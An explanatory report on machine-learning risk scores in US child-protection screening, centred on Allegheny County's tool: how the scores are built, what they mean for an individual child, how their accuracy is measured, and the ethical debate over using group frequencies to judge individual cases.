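# Machine-learning tools in child-welfare decisions: what they can and cannot tell caseworkers about individual children

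## How child-protection decisions are made and where a risk score enters

Public child-protection agencies receive allegations of child abuse and neglect, investigate some of them, and arrange help for the family or another home for the child. In the United States, states run these agencies themselves or supervise counties that do. Child Welfare Information Gateway's *How the Child Welfare System Works* (2025), a federal factsheet, also lists reunification and adoption among their duties. Since 2016, a few agencies have also given their staff a predictive risk model, which is a statistical model that is fitted to past administrative records and estimates how likely a later event is for a child. The worker sees the estimate as a risk score, often a number from 1 to 20. Researchers have built other tools that sort families into groups of similar cases and, more recently, tools that process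 the text of case notes.

How much a caseworker can learn about one child from a risk score depends partly on which decision the score informs and which event it predicts, neither of which is obvious from the number alone.

### From the hotline call to the courtroom

A case begins when someone reports an allegation of abuse or neglect to the agency, usually by telephone. Agencies and researchers often call this report a "referral". Child Trends' *Referrals to Child Welfare Agencies for Child Maltreatment Continue to Rise* found that people who meet children through their work made over 70 percent of investigated reports in 2023, and that police and school staff made more than half of those.

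A worker at the agency then screens the report, deciding whether to send it on for investigation ("screen it in") or not ("screen it out"). According to Child Welfare Information Gateway, workers screen out a report when it contains too little information to follow up, or when the situation falls outside the state's legal definition of abuse or neglect. They may still refer the caller to community services or the police.

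Agencies screen out about half of the reports they receive. The latest edition of *Child Maltreatment*, the Children's Bureau's annual federal count, came out in January 2026 and covers 2024. According to Child Welfare Monitor's *Child Maltreatment 2024* (2026), which draws on that edition, agencies received 4.365 million reports, screened in 47.1 percent of them, and found 532,228 children to be victims. The victim figure counts children, not reports, so dividing it by the number of reports does not give a meaningful rate.

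Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh and has 1.2 million residents, uses the most heavily studied risk score in the field. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes each stage of the county's process. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan also built the county's tool, which matters more for the paper's findings than for its account of procedure. State staff first sort each report into one of two legal categories. "Child Protective Services" reports allege abuse as state law defines it, and the law requires an investigation of every one. "General Protective Services" reports mostly allege neglect, and the county can choose whether to investigate them, or "screen them in." A call screener makes a recommendation, and a supervisor decides whether to approve it. Between January 2010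 and September 2019, the county screened in 44.4 percent of the 79,725 neglect-type reports in the researchers' sample.

The screener never meets the family. She decides from the caller's account, the children's ages and whatever the county's linked records hold about the people named. Her office makes more than 80 such decisions a day. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that screeners do not learn what happened to the families they screened in or out, except in rare cases where a child died or nearly died.

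A screened-in report passes to an investigator in a regional office, who visits the home, speaks to relatives and teachers, and may collect medical information. States set deadlines for this work. The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families' *Wisconsin’s Child Welfare Process Explained* gives a response time of 24 hours or five business days, depending on what the reporter said. Pennsylvania requires investigators to finish within 60 days of the report. The investigator can therefore see the child and has weeks to gather information, whereas the screener worked from a phone call and a file.

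The investigation can end in substantiation, the official finding that abuse or neglect occurred. Most of these findings, too, involve neglect. CWLA's *The Nation's Children* (2026) attributes 65.4 percent of maltreatment among victims in 2024 to neglect, 15.7 percent to physical abuse and 7.7 percent to sexual abuse. In Allegheny the investigator and a supervisor also decide whether to open a case, which can lead to monitoring by a social worker or to services that the parents accept voluntarily or are compelled to accept.

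Removal means taking the child from home into foster care or another placement, and it needs a court order. The judge considers whether the home is safe. According to the Center for Justice Innovation (2022), the judge also orders family visits and the services that parents must complete. The judge may speak to the child or appoint a lawyer for them. Removal can happen at any point during an investigation or after a case opens, but it is uncommon. In Allegheny, 5.4 percent of neglect-type reports led to the removal of at least one child within three months. Among reports that screeners sent to investigation, the figure was 9.2 percent.

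### What a wrong decision costs

If a screener wrongly screens out a report, a child stays in a dangerous home and nobody from the agency visits. *Kentucky Child Welfare Screen-Outs Leave Kids at Risk, Records Show* (2026), from the small Louisville outlet Focal News, describes dozens of Kentucky children who died or nearly died after the state had screened out earlier reports about them. Such a count shows that the error happens and how bad it can be, but it doesn't give an error rate because it leaves out the children with similar reports who came to no harm.

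The opposite mistake is to investigate a family that has not mistreated anyone and, at worst, to take a child away from adequate parents. Lance McCleve of Idaho's health department, quoted in StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?*, called foster care "traumatic for children" and "disruptive for families". The same article cites a United Nations report that neglect allegations account for more than 75 percent of US foster-care removals, and that many of them arise from unstable housing, food shortages or poor access to medical care. This confusion of poverty with neglect matters for Allegheny's score because neglect-type reports are the ones it helps to screen. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) noted soon after the score's launch that such calls sometimes signal serious danger and sometimes only a family's lack of money.

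Any cut-off on a score implies a weighting of the two errors, but how to weigh them is not a statistical question. Rittenhouse and colleagues argue that missing a child who later needs foster care is the worse mistake, and that a high-risk family may gain from an investigation even if the child is not removed, because services can come with it. That benefit depends on whether the family receives the services and experiences them as help. Parents, lawyers and social workers in discussion groups summarised by the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) tended to see agencies as punitive and the scores as an extension of surveillance.

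### How workers judged risk before the models

Until August 2016, Allegheny's screeners had no assessment tool. The county expected them to look through a family's records, but it gave little guidance on how to use the information and could not check whether they had looked. Rittenhouse and colleagues gathered from conversations with staff that screeners relied mainly on the child's age and the nature of the allegation. Both are sensible things to consider, but two screeners using unaided judgement can read the same file differently, and neither can take in years of records during a busy shift.

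As evidence of poor screening, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services reports that screeners sent almost half of the lowest-risk cases to investigation and screened out one in four of the highest-risk ones. "Risk" here almost certainly means the model's score, calculated retroactively for old reports. If so, the figures measure how often screeners and the model disagreed, and later outcomes are needed to judge which was right.

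Team discussion partly guards against one worker's misreading of a report, because several workers question each other's readings. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) draws on verbatim transcripts of such discussions, in which workers could see a risk score. When workers disagreed with a score, they objected that it gave too much weight to a family's past and did not account for context. Discussion is useful mainly because it supplies that context, though it takes up several people's time.

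With structured assessment tools, a worker fills in a fixed questionnaire, and preset rules turn the answers into a risk level or a recommended response. The best known is Structured Decision Making, a set of such questionnaires; about two thirds of US states use a version of its risk tool. The family risk assessment, which California uses, rates how likely a family is to come to harm or return to the agency's attention. The intake tool helps decide whether a report meets the criteria for investigation and how quickly someone must respond. The Kentucky Legislative Research Commission's *Screening Of Child Maltreatment Claims In Kentucky*, adopted in October 2026, sets out a whole state intake process built around the intake tool. The process starts with pre-screening, which automatically removes some reports, then covers the specific allegations, the preliminary, consultative and final decisions,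 and the response time. The commission also lists common criticisms of the process, including that it fails to link repeated reports or to distinguish neglect from poverty.

The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which has a rival product to defend, lists several faults in questionnaires. They must be short enough for a busy worker to finish, so they leave things out. Some items are matters of opinion, workers make mistakes filling them in, and hardly any agency has tested its questionnaire on its own population. The US Administration for Children and Families, the federal agency that funds and oversees much of this work, broadly agrees. It wrote in *Predictive Analytics in Child Welfare Demonstration Grants* (2026) that many manual tools have poor predictive power, and that professional judgement on its own is prone to error, particularly where staff turnover and caseloads are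 high.

### Building the Allegheny score

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool replaces the questionnaire with records the county already holds. The version now in use appears to be version 3, which screeners have seen since July 2019. Rittenhouse and colleagues still described it as the most recent in July 2026, though the county's web page doesn't list a version. The fullest public account of how the developers built the model, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), covers version 2. Version 3 predicts the same event from the same broad kinds of record.

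The developers extracted 82,211 records from April 2010 to July 2014, each pairing one child with one report. The records covered 46,507 children, and the data ran to July 2016, which gave at least two years of follow-up for every child. To fit the model, the developers kept only the 45,801 records where the county had screened the report in. The model therefore estimates what happens if a report is investigated.

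Each record includes 451 variables from linked databases: the allegations, the child's birth record, earlier contacts with child protection, and the family's history with jail, juvenile probation and behavioural health services. The variables describe the child, the parents, the other children and the alleged perpetrator. The model does not use race as a predictor. Version 2 dropped public-benefit records and most mental-health diagnoses because the county's definitions had changed since the years covered by the training data.

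The developers then chose court-ordered removal from home within two years as the target outcome, the recorded event that the model learns to predict. The first version of the tool had also predicted whether someone would report a screened-out child again. Its designers dropped that prediction partly because high scores could come from custody disputes, where relatives phone in the same complaint repeatedly. Reporting was also the stage with the greatest racial disproportion. And when the developers compared the scores with hospital records of injuries, the re-report model added nothing to the removal model.

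Removal is still a proxy for harm. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services' page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* describes the score as estimating the likelihood that a child will experience "harm" within two years. This is imprecise because the model predicts removal, and a child can be harmed without a court ever hearing of it or be removed from a home where they would have been safe.

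Fitting means finding a weight for each variable. In the usual form for a yes-or-no outcome, the model turns a weighted sum into a probability:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_kx_k)}}$$

Here the *x*'s are a child's recorded characteristics and the *b*'s are the weights. The developers chose the weights with a method called LASSO, which fits them to past outcomes while penalizing their total size. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which left 126 variables in the model. The developers fitted the weights on about 70 percent of the records and tested them on the rest, keeping all the children named in one report in the same group. They did this because version 1 had placed some siblings in different groups, so the training data contained near-copies of test cases and the model's accuracy looked better than it was.

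The screener sees a score from 1 to 20, not the predicted probability. The developers ranked the records by predicted probability and divided them into twenty equal bands, so a score of 20 means that the child is in the top 5 percent of reported children in the data. It does not mean that removal is certain, or even more likely than not. The tool scores every child in the household but displays only the highest score, which may not belong to the child the caller was worried about. Using the highest score also helps explain why scores of 18 to 20 triggered the high-risk procedure for 24 percent of reports under version 2, although they should cover only 15 percent of child records.

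If a report scores 18 or above and a child under 16 lives in the home, the screener sees the words "High-Risk Protocol" instead of a number, and the software sets the decision to "screen in" by default. A supervisor can override this but has to record a reason. If a report scores 12 or below and no child under seven lives in the home, the tool recommends screening it out, and staff can reject that recommendation without a supervisor's approval. The county has changed the cut-offs for this recommendation over the years. Reports between these two groups appear as a number on a bar running from green to red, with no recommendation.

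In an early study that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services summarises, supervisors overrode about a quarter of the default screen-ins. Once the county has decided to investigate, neither the investigator nor any later caseworker sees the score. The software also generates a score for reports of abuse, but the law already requires the county to investigate those, so the score plays no part in the decision.

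So only a worker who has not met the child sees the score. Other agencies do this differently. McCleve described a module in Idaho's planned system that would show risk scores to staff supervising open cases, who may already know the family well.

### Terms for accuracy

Developers and critics quote several accuracy measures that are easy to confuse. In this invented example, a model scores 1,000 reported children and flags the 150 with the highest scores as high risk, and the agency then waits two years.

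| | Removed within two years | Not removed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 60 | 90 | 150 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 810 | 850 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of all the children who experience the outcome, here 100 in 1,000, or 10 percent. The 90 flagged children who stayed at home are false positives. The 40 unflagged children whom a court removed are false negatives. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged children who experience the outcome, here 60 out of 150, or 40 percent. This imaginary model is fairly capable, but it is still wrong about most of the children it flags. The positive predictive value also depends on the base rate. If a court removed only 50 of the 1,000 children, and the model flagged the same percentage of removed children and the same percentage of other children as before, the value would fall to 24 percent.

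Some researchers use terms such as "false negative" to describe the agency's decisions instead of the model's flags. Rittenhouse and colleagues count a report as a false negative if staff screened it out and the child was removed from home within six months, whatever the risk score was.

The AUC (area under the curve) measures how well a model ranks children. It is the chance that the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen child whom a court later removed than to a randomly chosen child who stayed at home, counting ties as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The table contains 90,000 possible pairs of a removed child and one who stayed at home, and the AUC would be 0.75 if the flag were the only information available. Version 2 of the Allegheny tool had an AUC of about 0.76 on its test records.

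A model is well calibrated when its predicted probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If the model had given each of the 150 flagged children a 40 percent chance of removal, it would be well calibrated for that group. If it had given them all 70 percent, it would be badly calibrated, but the AUC would stay the same because the order of the children would not change. A worker needs the calibration figures, not just a score from 1 to 20, to know how likely removal is for children with a given score.

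All of these measures apply only to prediction, where a recorded outcome eventually shows whether the model was right. Clustering groups similar cases without predicting an outcome, so it has no false positives in this sense and needs a different kind of test.

### How far the tools have spread

Ten years after Allegheny County launched its tool, predictive risk models remain unusual in American child protection. The ACLU's *Family Surveillance by Algorithm* (2021) found that agencies in 26 states and the District of Columbia had considered such tools and that at least 11 states had used them. When ACF gathered 21 state and local agencies for a roundtable in December 2025, StateScoop reported that only four of the states represented had counties using the models: California, Colorado, Oregon and Pennsylvania. Oregon may not belong on that list, because Rittenhouse and colleagues say the state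 halted its tool after concerns about its effect on Black families. Known users include Los Angeles County and three Colorado counties, Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas. Idaho planned to begin statewide use in March 2026.

That same month the federal government firmly endorsed predictive models. ACF's *Modernizing Child Welfare Technologies and Tools* (2026), an issue brief dated March 5, describes the manual tools that most agencies depend on as slow to complete, open to human error and of "minimal predictive accuracy". ACF says predictive models are more accurate and more consistent, and take far less staff time. It is more cautious about safety, saying that trials and other comparative studies indicate that the tools "have the potential" to make children safer and reduce disparities. The brief also proposes uses well beyond the hotline, such as overseeing open investigations, assigning staff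 and matching children with foster carers, without distinguishing current uses from possible ones. Each use would need its own target outcome and its own test, because good results at the hotline would not necessarily carry over.

Route Fifty's *HHS wants states to use more predictive analytics in child welfare* (2026) describes the federal push and continuing concerns about bias and surveillance. It also notes that the Justice Department was reportedly scrutinising Allegheny County's tool in 2023. The county responded at the time that the evidence suggested racial disparities in screening had narrowed, and that its staff make the final decisions.

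ACF followed the brief with $6 million in grants, awarded in August 2026 to ten jurisdictions for three-year pilots due to begin on September 30. OFA Peer TA's *ACF Awards $6 Million to 10 Jurisdictions* (2026) lists them as Indiana, Missouri, Nebraska, New Jersey, North Carolina, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, the District of Columbia and the Muscogee (Creek) Nation. Some will work on foster placements or on cutting caseworkers' paperwork rather than on scoring hotline calls, according to StateScoop's *ACF awards $6M for testing predictive analytics in 10 child welfare jurisdictions*. The grants require each site to keep monitoring its model, including how it re-weights the variables, whether its risk thresholds suit the local population, and when staff may override them.

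## Theory: what a group frequency says about one child

A risk score is based on how often courts removed earlier children with similar records. Allegheny's tool doesn't show screeners that frequency, but the one in Douglas County, Colorado, displays the predicted removal rate at each score from 1 to 20. Eiermann, Wildeman and colleagues, who studied transcripts of the county's screening meetings, report that at the time, children with scores below 9 had less than a 5 percent chance of removal within two years, and children with a score of 20 had a 35 percent chance.

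### What 35 percent means for 100 children

If the model is well calibrated, then among 100 children with the highest score, 20, courts will remove about 35 within two years and about 65 will stay at home. Because all 100 have the same score, a caseworker can't tell from it which 35 will be removed. If she forecast removal for all of them, she would be wrong about roughly 65. She would be right more often if she forecast that all of them would stay at home.

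The score is still informative, because removal is at least seven times as common among children who score 20 as among those who score below 9. But a low score doesn't rule out removal. If each of the twenty scores covered 100 children, 35 of those scoring 20 would be removed. Of the 800 scoring below 9, almost 40 would be removed if the rate were just under 5 percent. The real number is probably smaller, since 5 percent is only the upper limit, but a large low-risk group can contain about as many removals as a small high-risk one.

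Children with "similar records" may also have less in common than the phrase suggests. The Douglas County model uses 460 predictors, and hardly any two children will match on all of them. The model adds up weighted characteristics and treats children with the same total alike, so one child might reach a score of 20 through a long series of earlier reports and another through a quite different combination. *A Commentary on Statistical Assessment of Violence Recidivism Risk* (Imrey and Dawid, 2015) describes the same feature in tools that score violent offenders.

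### Very rare outcomes

Removal is fairly common among reported children, but death from abuse or neglect is extremely rare, and this changes what a flag means. USAFacts' *How many children experience abuse or neglect in the US?* estimates that 2,000 American children died this way in 2023. The Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023* puts the number of children in that year's reports at about 7,782,000. The base rate is therefore about 26 deaths per 100,000 reported children, or one in 3,900.

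Two more terms are useful here. Sensitivity is the share of children with the outcome whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of children without it whom the model leaves unflagged. If *s* is the sensitivity, *c* the specificity and *b* the base rate, the positive predictive value is

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{s\,b}{s\,b + (1-c)(1-b)}$$

A model with 99 percent sensitivity and specificity, far better than anything in child protection, would flag 1,980 of the 2,000 children who die. It would also flag 1 percent of the other 7,780,000, or 77,800 children, so only 2.5 percent of its flags would be right.

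A much weaker tool does far better when the outcome is common. Partners for Our Children, a child-welfare research organisation, cites an example from the social-work scholar Eileen Munro in which a tool has a sensitivity of 0.69 and a specificity of 0.74, and 40 percent of reports are substantiated. The first row below applies the formula to these figures.

| Outcome | Base rate | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flags that are right |
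|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiation | 40% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 64% |
| Death, same tool | 0.026% | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.07% |
| Death, imaginary tool | 0.026% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 2.5% |

Child Welfare Monitor argues that the federal death figures are unreliable, including the reported fall to 1,773 deaths in 2024. Even if the true number for 2023 were three times the official one, 93 percent of the imaginary model's flags would be false. The base rate above is probably too high, because it assumes that every child who died had already been reported. Veale's *Ethical Report Concerning Predictive Modelling in the Allegheny Babies and Families Project* (2019) states that the county's human services department had received no earlier report in about 65 percent of its child fatalities. If that share held for maltreatment deaths nationally, fewer than 1 percent of the flags would be right, and a hotline score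 would come too late for most of the children who die.

### Choosing the comparison group

The base rate depends on which children one counts. USAFacts gives a maltreatment death rate of 2.73 per 100,000 for all American children in 2023 and 24.1 per 100,000 for those under one. A three-month-old whom a neighbour has just reported belongs to both groups, and also to the group of reported children, whose rate is about 26 per 100,000. The rate for reported infants is presumably higher than all three, but it can't be calculated from them. Philosophers and statisticians call this the reference-class problem. One person belongs to many groups with different frequencies, and the frequencies alone don't show which to use.

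The rate of removal also depends on which group of children is counted. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019), which describes the first Allegheny tool, reports that courts removed 9 percent of all reported children from their homes within two years. The rate was 13 percent for children in screened-in reports and 5 percent for those in screened-out reports.

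Narrowing the group to children who more closely resemble the child in question leaves fewer past cases to count, and a group narrow enough to capture everything about her would contain only her. In *On Individual Risk*, Dawid (2014) also tries the reverse approach, starting from individual risks and working out what they imply about group frequencies. This leads to essentially unique values for the individual risks, but they hold only relative to a stated body of information, and usually no one can compute them. Any statement of a child's risk therefore needs to specify the information it is based on, such as a particular set of records. A screener with a phone call and an investigator who has visited the home can reasonably hold different probabilities for the same child on the same day.

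The comparison group may live outside the child's county. Developers trained the Douglas County model on records from the Denver area that excluded Douglas County. Applying the 35 percent figure to a local child means assuming that children with similar records are removed about as often in both places. That may be true, but confirming it requires data on local outcomes.

### When equally accurate models disagree

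Suppose two developers each build a model for the same 1,000 reported children, 100 of whom a court later removes. Each model flags 150 children and is right about 60, so they are equally good on that measure. They need not flag the same children, however:

| | Children | Removed | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models flag | 100 | 45 | 45% |
| Only the first flags | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| Only the second flags | 50 | 15 | 30% |
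| Neither flags | 800 | 25 | 3% |

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate a known phenomenon called predictive multiplicity. For 100 of these children, whether the screener sees a high-risk flag depends on which model the county happened to adopt. Imrey and Dawid accept that different instruments may classify the same person differently, and that there may be no objective reason to prefer one.

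The disagreement between the models is useful. In the example, removal is 1.5 times as common among children whom both models flag as among children whom only one flags. A worker who sees a single score can't know whether another reasonable model would have given this child a 20 or a 14, unless the agency has fitted other models and checked.

### The dispute over individual risk

Researchers who study violent reoffending have argued for years about whether they can learn anything useful about one person from the rate for that person's group. In 2007 Hart, Michie and Cooke concluded that they can learn almost nothing. They examined the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide, which sorts offenders into nine categories. In the fifth category, 41 of 116 people (35 percent) committed further violence, which happens to match the Douglas County figure for a score of 20. The group's 95 percent confidence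 interval, a range that allows for chance variation in the sample, was 27 to 44 percent. For an individual in the group, they gave an interval of 3 to 91 percent, and they called results with such margins "virtually meaningless" for individuals.

They obtained the wider interval by using the group formula with 1 instead of 116 as the number of people observed. Imrey and Dawid reject this as bad statistics. One person either reoffends or doesn't, so no one could observe a 35 percent rate in a sample of one. The formula also estimates the group's rate whatever number is entered, so changing the number doesn't make the result apply to an individual.

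Their deeper objection is that no method could produce the interval Hart and colleagues wanted. They compare two imaginary populations. In the first, every person has a 60 percent chance of reoffending. In the second, 60 percent of people are certain to reoffend and the rest are certain not to. If we draw two people at random from either population, the chances that both, one or neither will reoffend are 36, 48 and 16 percent. No sample, however large, can distinguish the two populations if it includes only one outcome per person.

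The same holds for the 100 children who score 20. Perhaps each has a 35 percent chance of removal, or perhaps 35 were always going to be removed and 65 never were. Presumably the children's chances differ without all being 0 or 100 percent, but researchers can't tell from the records how much they differ. To find out, a researcher would have to observe the same child's outcome repeatedly under stable conditions, as doctors can with migraines or epileptic seizures.

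The model uses a child's characteristics to place the child in a group, and the estimate comes from what happened to other people in that group. Imrey and Dawid therefore call such estimates "individualized" rather than individual. They blame much of the confusion on phrases such as "her risk", which make the number sound like a property of the person.

They still think a group estimate can be valuable. If courts can distinguish groups with high rates of violence from groups with low rates and act on the difference, violence will fall, even though nobody can say which individuals would have offended. Mossman (2015), in *From Group Data to Useful Probabilities*, defends the same view with a story about two sisters who bet on pennies drawn from nine jars. In 111 draws from one jar, 19 pennies were from the Denver mint, so one sister prices a ticket that pays a dollar if the next penny is from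 Denver at 17 cents. The other sister knows of a trend across the jars and thinks the ticket is worth more. Neither can predict the next penny, but both have sensible grounds for a bet. Mossman argues that people estimate probabilities to decide what to do, and that Hart and colleagues mistook this for an attempt to predict a single outcome.

For a screener the decision is whether to send someone to the home. Write *p* for the probability that the child is in danger, *M* for the harm of leaving such a child unvisited and *F* for the harm of visiting a family needlessly. On a simple reckoning, a visit is worthwhile when

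$$\frac{M}{F} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

If removal were a perfect sign of danger, a score of 20 would justify a visit as long as a missed child was at least about 1.9 times as bad as a needless visit. For the imaginary model of deaths, where *p* is 2.5 percent, a missed child would have to be about 39 times as bad. Many people would accept that ratio for a short visit, but few would for taking a child into care. *Predictive analytics in child protection* (Munro, 2019) stresses that both errors seriously harm the child and family, so *F* is never zero.

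Imrey and Dawid make the stronger statistical argument. Hart and colleagues were right that a worker can't be confident about one person's outcome, but the figure of 35 percent already reflects that uncertainty, and an interval of 3 to 91 percent adds no information.

### Statistical and clinical judgement

A worker could ignore the score and rely on her own reading of the case. The psychologist Paul Meehl compared the two approaches in 1954, using "clinical" for a specialist's informal judgement and "statistical" for a rule derived from past frequencies. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews the evidence since then. In one large meta-analysis of 136 predictions, statistical rules did clearly better in 46 percent, the two were about equal in 48 percent, and clinicians did clearly better in fewer than 6 percent. A second, of 48 predictions, favoured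 statistical rules in 52 percent and clinicians in 10 percent.

The difference in accuracy between statistical prediction and expert judgement can be small. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess scored 1,000 men who came before the Illinois parole board, giving each man one point for each of 21 favourable factors he had. Burgess's predictions were correct for 86 percent of the men he expected to succeed on parole, compared with 85 and 80 percent for two prison psychiatrists. They were correct for 51 percent of the men he expected to fail, compared with 30 and 51 percent for the psychiatrists. However, the psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while his method gave a prediction for every man.

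Recht argues that statistical rules win almost by definition once people agree to judge forecasts by their average success. Suppose a share *q* of children with identical records are later removed, and a forecaster gives each of them a probability *p*. A common penalty, the Brier score, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome, which averages

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2$$

The average penalty is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so the best forecast for every child in the group is the group's frequency. For children who score 20, a forecast of 35 percent gives an average penalty of about 0.23. If a worker instead picked 35 of 100 such children at random, and forecast that they were certain to be removed and the rest certain to stay at home, her average penalty would be about 0.46. To do better than the 35 percent forecast, she would have to pick at least 24 of the 35 correctly, compared with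 about 12 by chance.

The proof holds only if the worker and the score use the same information, as the clinicians and rules that Meehl compared did. A screener also hears the caller. If what she hears distinguishes some of the 100 children from the others, they no longer form one group, and she can do better than the score. Meehl's evidence is a good reason to distrust a worker who only re-weighs the records the model has already used, but it doesn't show that the score alone predicts better than a worker who has the score and additional information.

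### When an extra fact should outweigh the score

Meehl's example of such a fact is a broken leg. An actuarial table puts the chance that a Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on a Friday at 90 percent, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows this should lower the estimate to nearly zero. The exception is persuasive because the table does not account for the leg, the injury is beyond doubt, and it would almost certainly keep him from going.

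Few facts about a family come close to that standard, but the effect of a weaker fact is easy to calculate. A probability of 35 percent means odds of 35 to 65. Suppose a screener learns something that is four times as common among similar children who stay at home as among those whom courts remove. The odds fall to a quarter of their previous value, and the probability drops to about 12 percent. If the fact is equally common in both groups, the probability should not change, however vivid the fact is.

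Whether a fact is new depends on the tool. Suppose the screener hears that the man whose conduct led to several earlier reports has gone to prison. The Douglas County model has no data on parents' criminal records, so this is new information there. Allegheny's model already uses jail records, so a screener who adjusted the score for his record would risk counting it twice. But a recent jail stay might raise the family's score even though the man's absence has made the child safer. The screener would then be correcting how the model weights a fact already in its data, which is harder to do well than adding a missing fact.

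Meehl did not think a worker's certainty that a case is different was enough to justify an exception. He wanted to count how often clinicians were right when they made exceptions, and to ignore their exceptions if the table did better. An agency could do this by logging each disagreement between worker and score. If workers judge 100 children with a score of 20 to be safer than the score implies, and courts remove 35 of them anyway, the workers' reasons added nothing, but if courts remove only 12, the reasons look useful. Memorable cases can't replace the count because, as Imrey and Dawid warn, stories in which clinical judgement beat the statistics surface more readily than stories in which it failed.

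Meehl's check is harder to apply to child protection than to cinema visits because the worker's decision affects the outcome. If she screens out a report, it doesn't lead to an investigator's visit, so a removal becomes less likely whether or not the child is safe. A low removal rate among her exceptions might therefore reflect good judgement or just the lack of visits. A fair check needs an outcome that the agency's own decision doesn't produce, such as a hospital record of an injury.

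### Risk and benefit

A perfectly calibrated score would still leave out something a screener needs, because it describes how likely an event is and not what the agency can do about it. The benefit of a visit to a child is the difference between two probabilities:

$$\text{benefit} = P(\text{harm without a visit}) - P(\text{harm with a visit})$$

Suppose one child has a 30 percent chance of harm without a visit and a 28 percent chance with one, because the available services don't address the family's problem. Another child's chance falls from 10 percent to 2 percent because a visit gets a dangerous heater replaced. Without a visit, the first child's risk is three times the second's, but a visit reduces the second child's risk by four times as much. Ranking the children by risk would therefore put them in the wrong order if the aim is to prevent harm.

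Allegheny's model estimates the chance of removal after an investigation, which is neither of these two probabilities. A high score doesn't show that an investigation would help the child. It is even less reason to think removal would help, because the model only predicts removal, and no one has tested it as a treatment. Thirteen percent of children were removed after a screen-in and 5 percent after a screen-out, but this gap doesn't measure the effect of investigating. Screeners chose which reports to send on, so the two groups differed from the start.

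Tim Dare and Eileen Gambrill raised this problem in an ethical review that the Allegheny County Department of Human Services published with the tool's documentation. They cite a World Health Organization principle that a screening programme needs a treatment for the condition it detects, and ask what good it does to diagnose more asthma without effective treatment. The county replied that the investigation prompted by a score is itself the "intervention", and that it identifies the families who need proven services. That explains why an agency might want a score at the hotline, but the benefit to the child depends on what the investigator finds and what the county can then offer.

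### Ethical arguments over group estimates

Dare and Gambrill nevertheless supported the tool. They argued mainly that it should be judged against the alternatives, since screeners already make these decisions with errors and biases of their own. They believed it was more accurate than questionnaires or professional judgement and that outsiders could check its errors more easily. They found it "hard to conceive of an ethical argument against" using the most accurate instrument. The county described them as an independent team, but the developers' report lists both as members of the consortium that won the contract to build the tool. This weakens their review as an outside endorsement, though it doesn't refute their reasoning.

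Their approval came with conditions, including staff training, monitoring, adequate funding and a supportive response to families. Their argument depends heavily on the last condition. Dare and Gambrill accept that a record of contact with the agency may make the model's estimate of a family's risk too high, and that racial bias may have shaped the record. They think this matters less than it does in predictive policing, because a high score leads to further inquiry and help rather than punishment. If parents have good reason to experience an investigation as a threat, that distinction is much weaker.

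Veale instead distinguishes offers of help from investigations. He reviewed another Allegheny model, which would select new mothers for an offer of voluntary services. He argues that opening an investigation uses the power of the state against a private citizen, even if an algorithm only partly informs the decision. He recommended that the county pledge never to use that model to start investigations, and that it give families a second way into the services through a health worker's judgement. On this view, an error rate that is acceptable for an offer of help can be unacceptable for a visit that parents can't refuse.

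Other critics say that prediction is the wrong task. Recht quotes Wang, Kapoor, Barocas and Narayanan, who argue in *Against Predictive Optimization* (2024) that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not "help us discover better interventions". On this view, the gap between risk and benefit is a reason to object to prediction in principle. This is also a direct reply to Dare and Gambrill, because even the most accurate instrument may predict something that shouldn't decide the case. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston and Kawakami (2022) propose that agencies work through a set of questions before building anything, to settle whether the predictive task is legitimate and the data suit it.

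The oldest objection is that nobody should be judged by what other people did. In a passage that Meehl quoted, the psychologist Gordon Allport argued that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular one has an 80 percent chance of reoffending. The epidemiologist Bradford Hill gave the standard reply that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience of earlier patients is useless too. A caseworker who says that a home "feels like" one where a child came to harm is also reasoning from a group, though a smaller, unrecorded one. Hill's reply justifies learning from other cases, but not treating the family as though the predicted event had already happened. Dare and Gambrill wanted staff training to warn against doing that.

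## How well models predict outcomes in past cases

Developers usually measure a risk model's accuracy on past cases whose outcomes the agency has recorded. They fit the model on some of the cases, use it to score the others, and compare the scores with what happened to the children. These tests are quick and affect no family, and most of what researchers know about the models' accuracy comes from them.

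### Keeping the test cases separate

Vaithianathan and colleagues fitted the model for version 2 of the Allegheny tool on 32,224 records of investigated children and tested it on another 13,577. They needed a separate test set because a flexible model can partly memorise the cases it is fitted on, and then look more accurate than it will be on new ones. Data leakage, in which information about the test cases reaches the model during fitting, also makes a model look more accurate than it will be on new cases.

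Version 1 had this kind of leakage because it split siblings between the two sets. In early 2017 the developers tried a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, its AUC was 0.88, compared with 0.77 for the regression model then in use. It seemed to flag 77 percent of the children whom courts later removed, up from 58 percent, and the developers recommended adding it to the tool. When they tested a random forest for version 2, with siblings kept together, its AUC was 0.76, the same as for the simpler LASSO model they chose. Leakage probably explains much of the drop, since a random forest can memorise near-copies more easily than a regression can, but version 2 also used somewhat different records.

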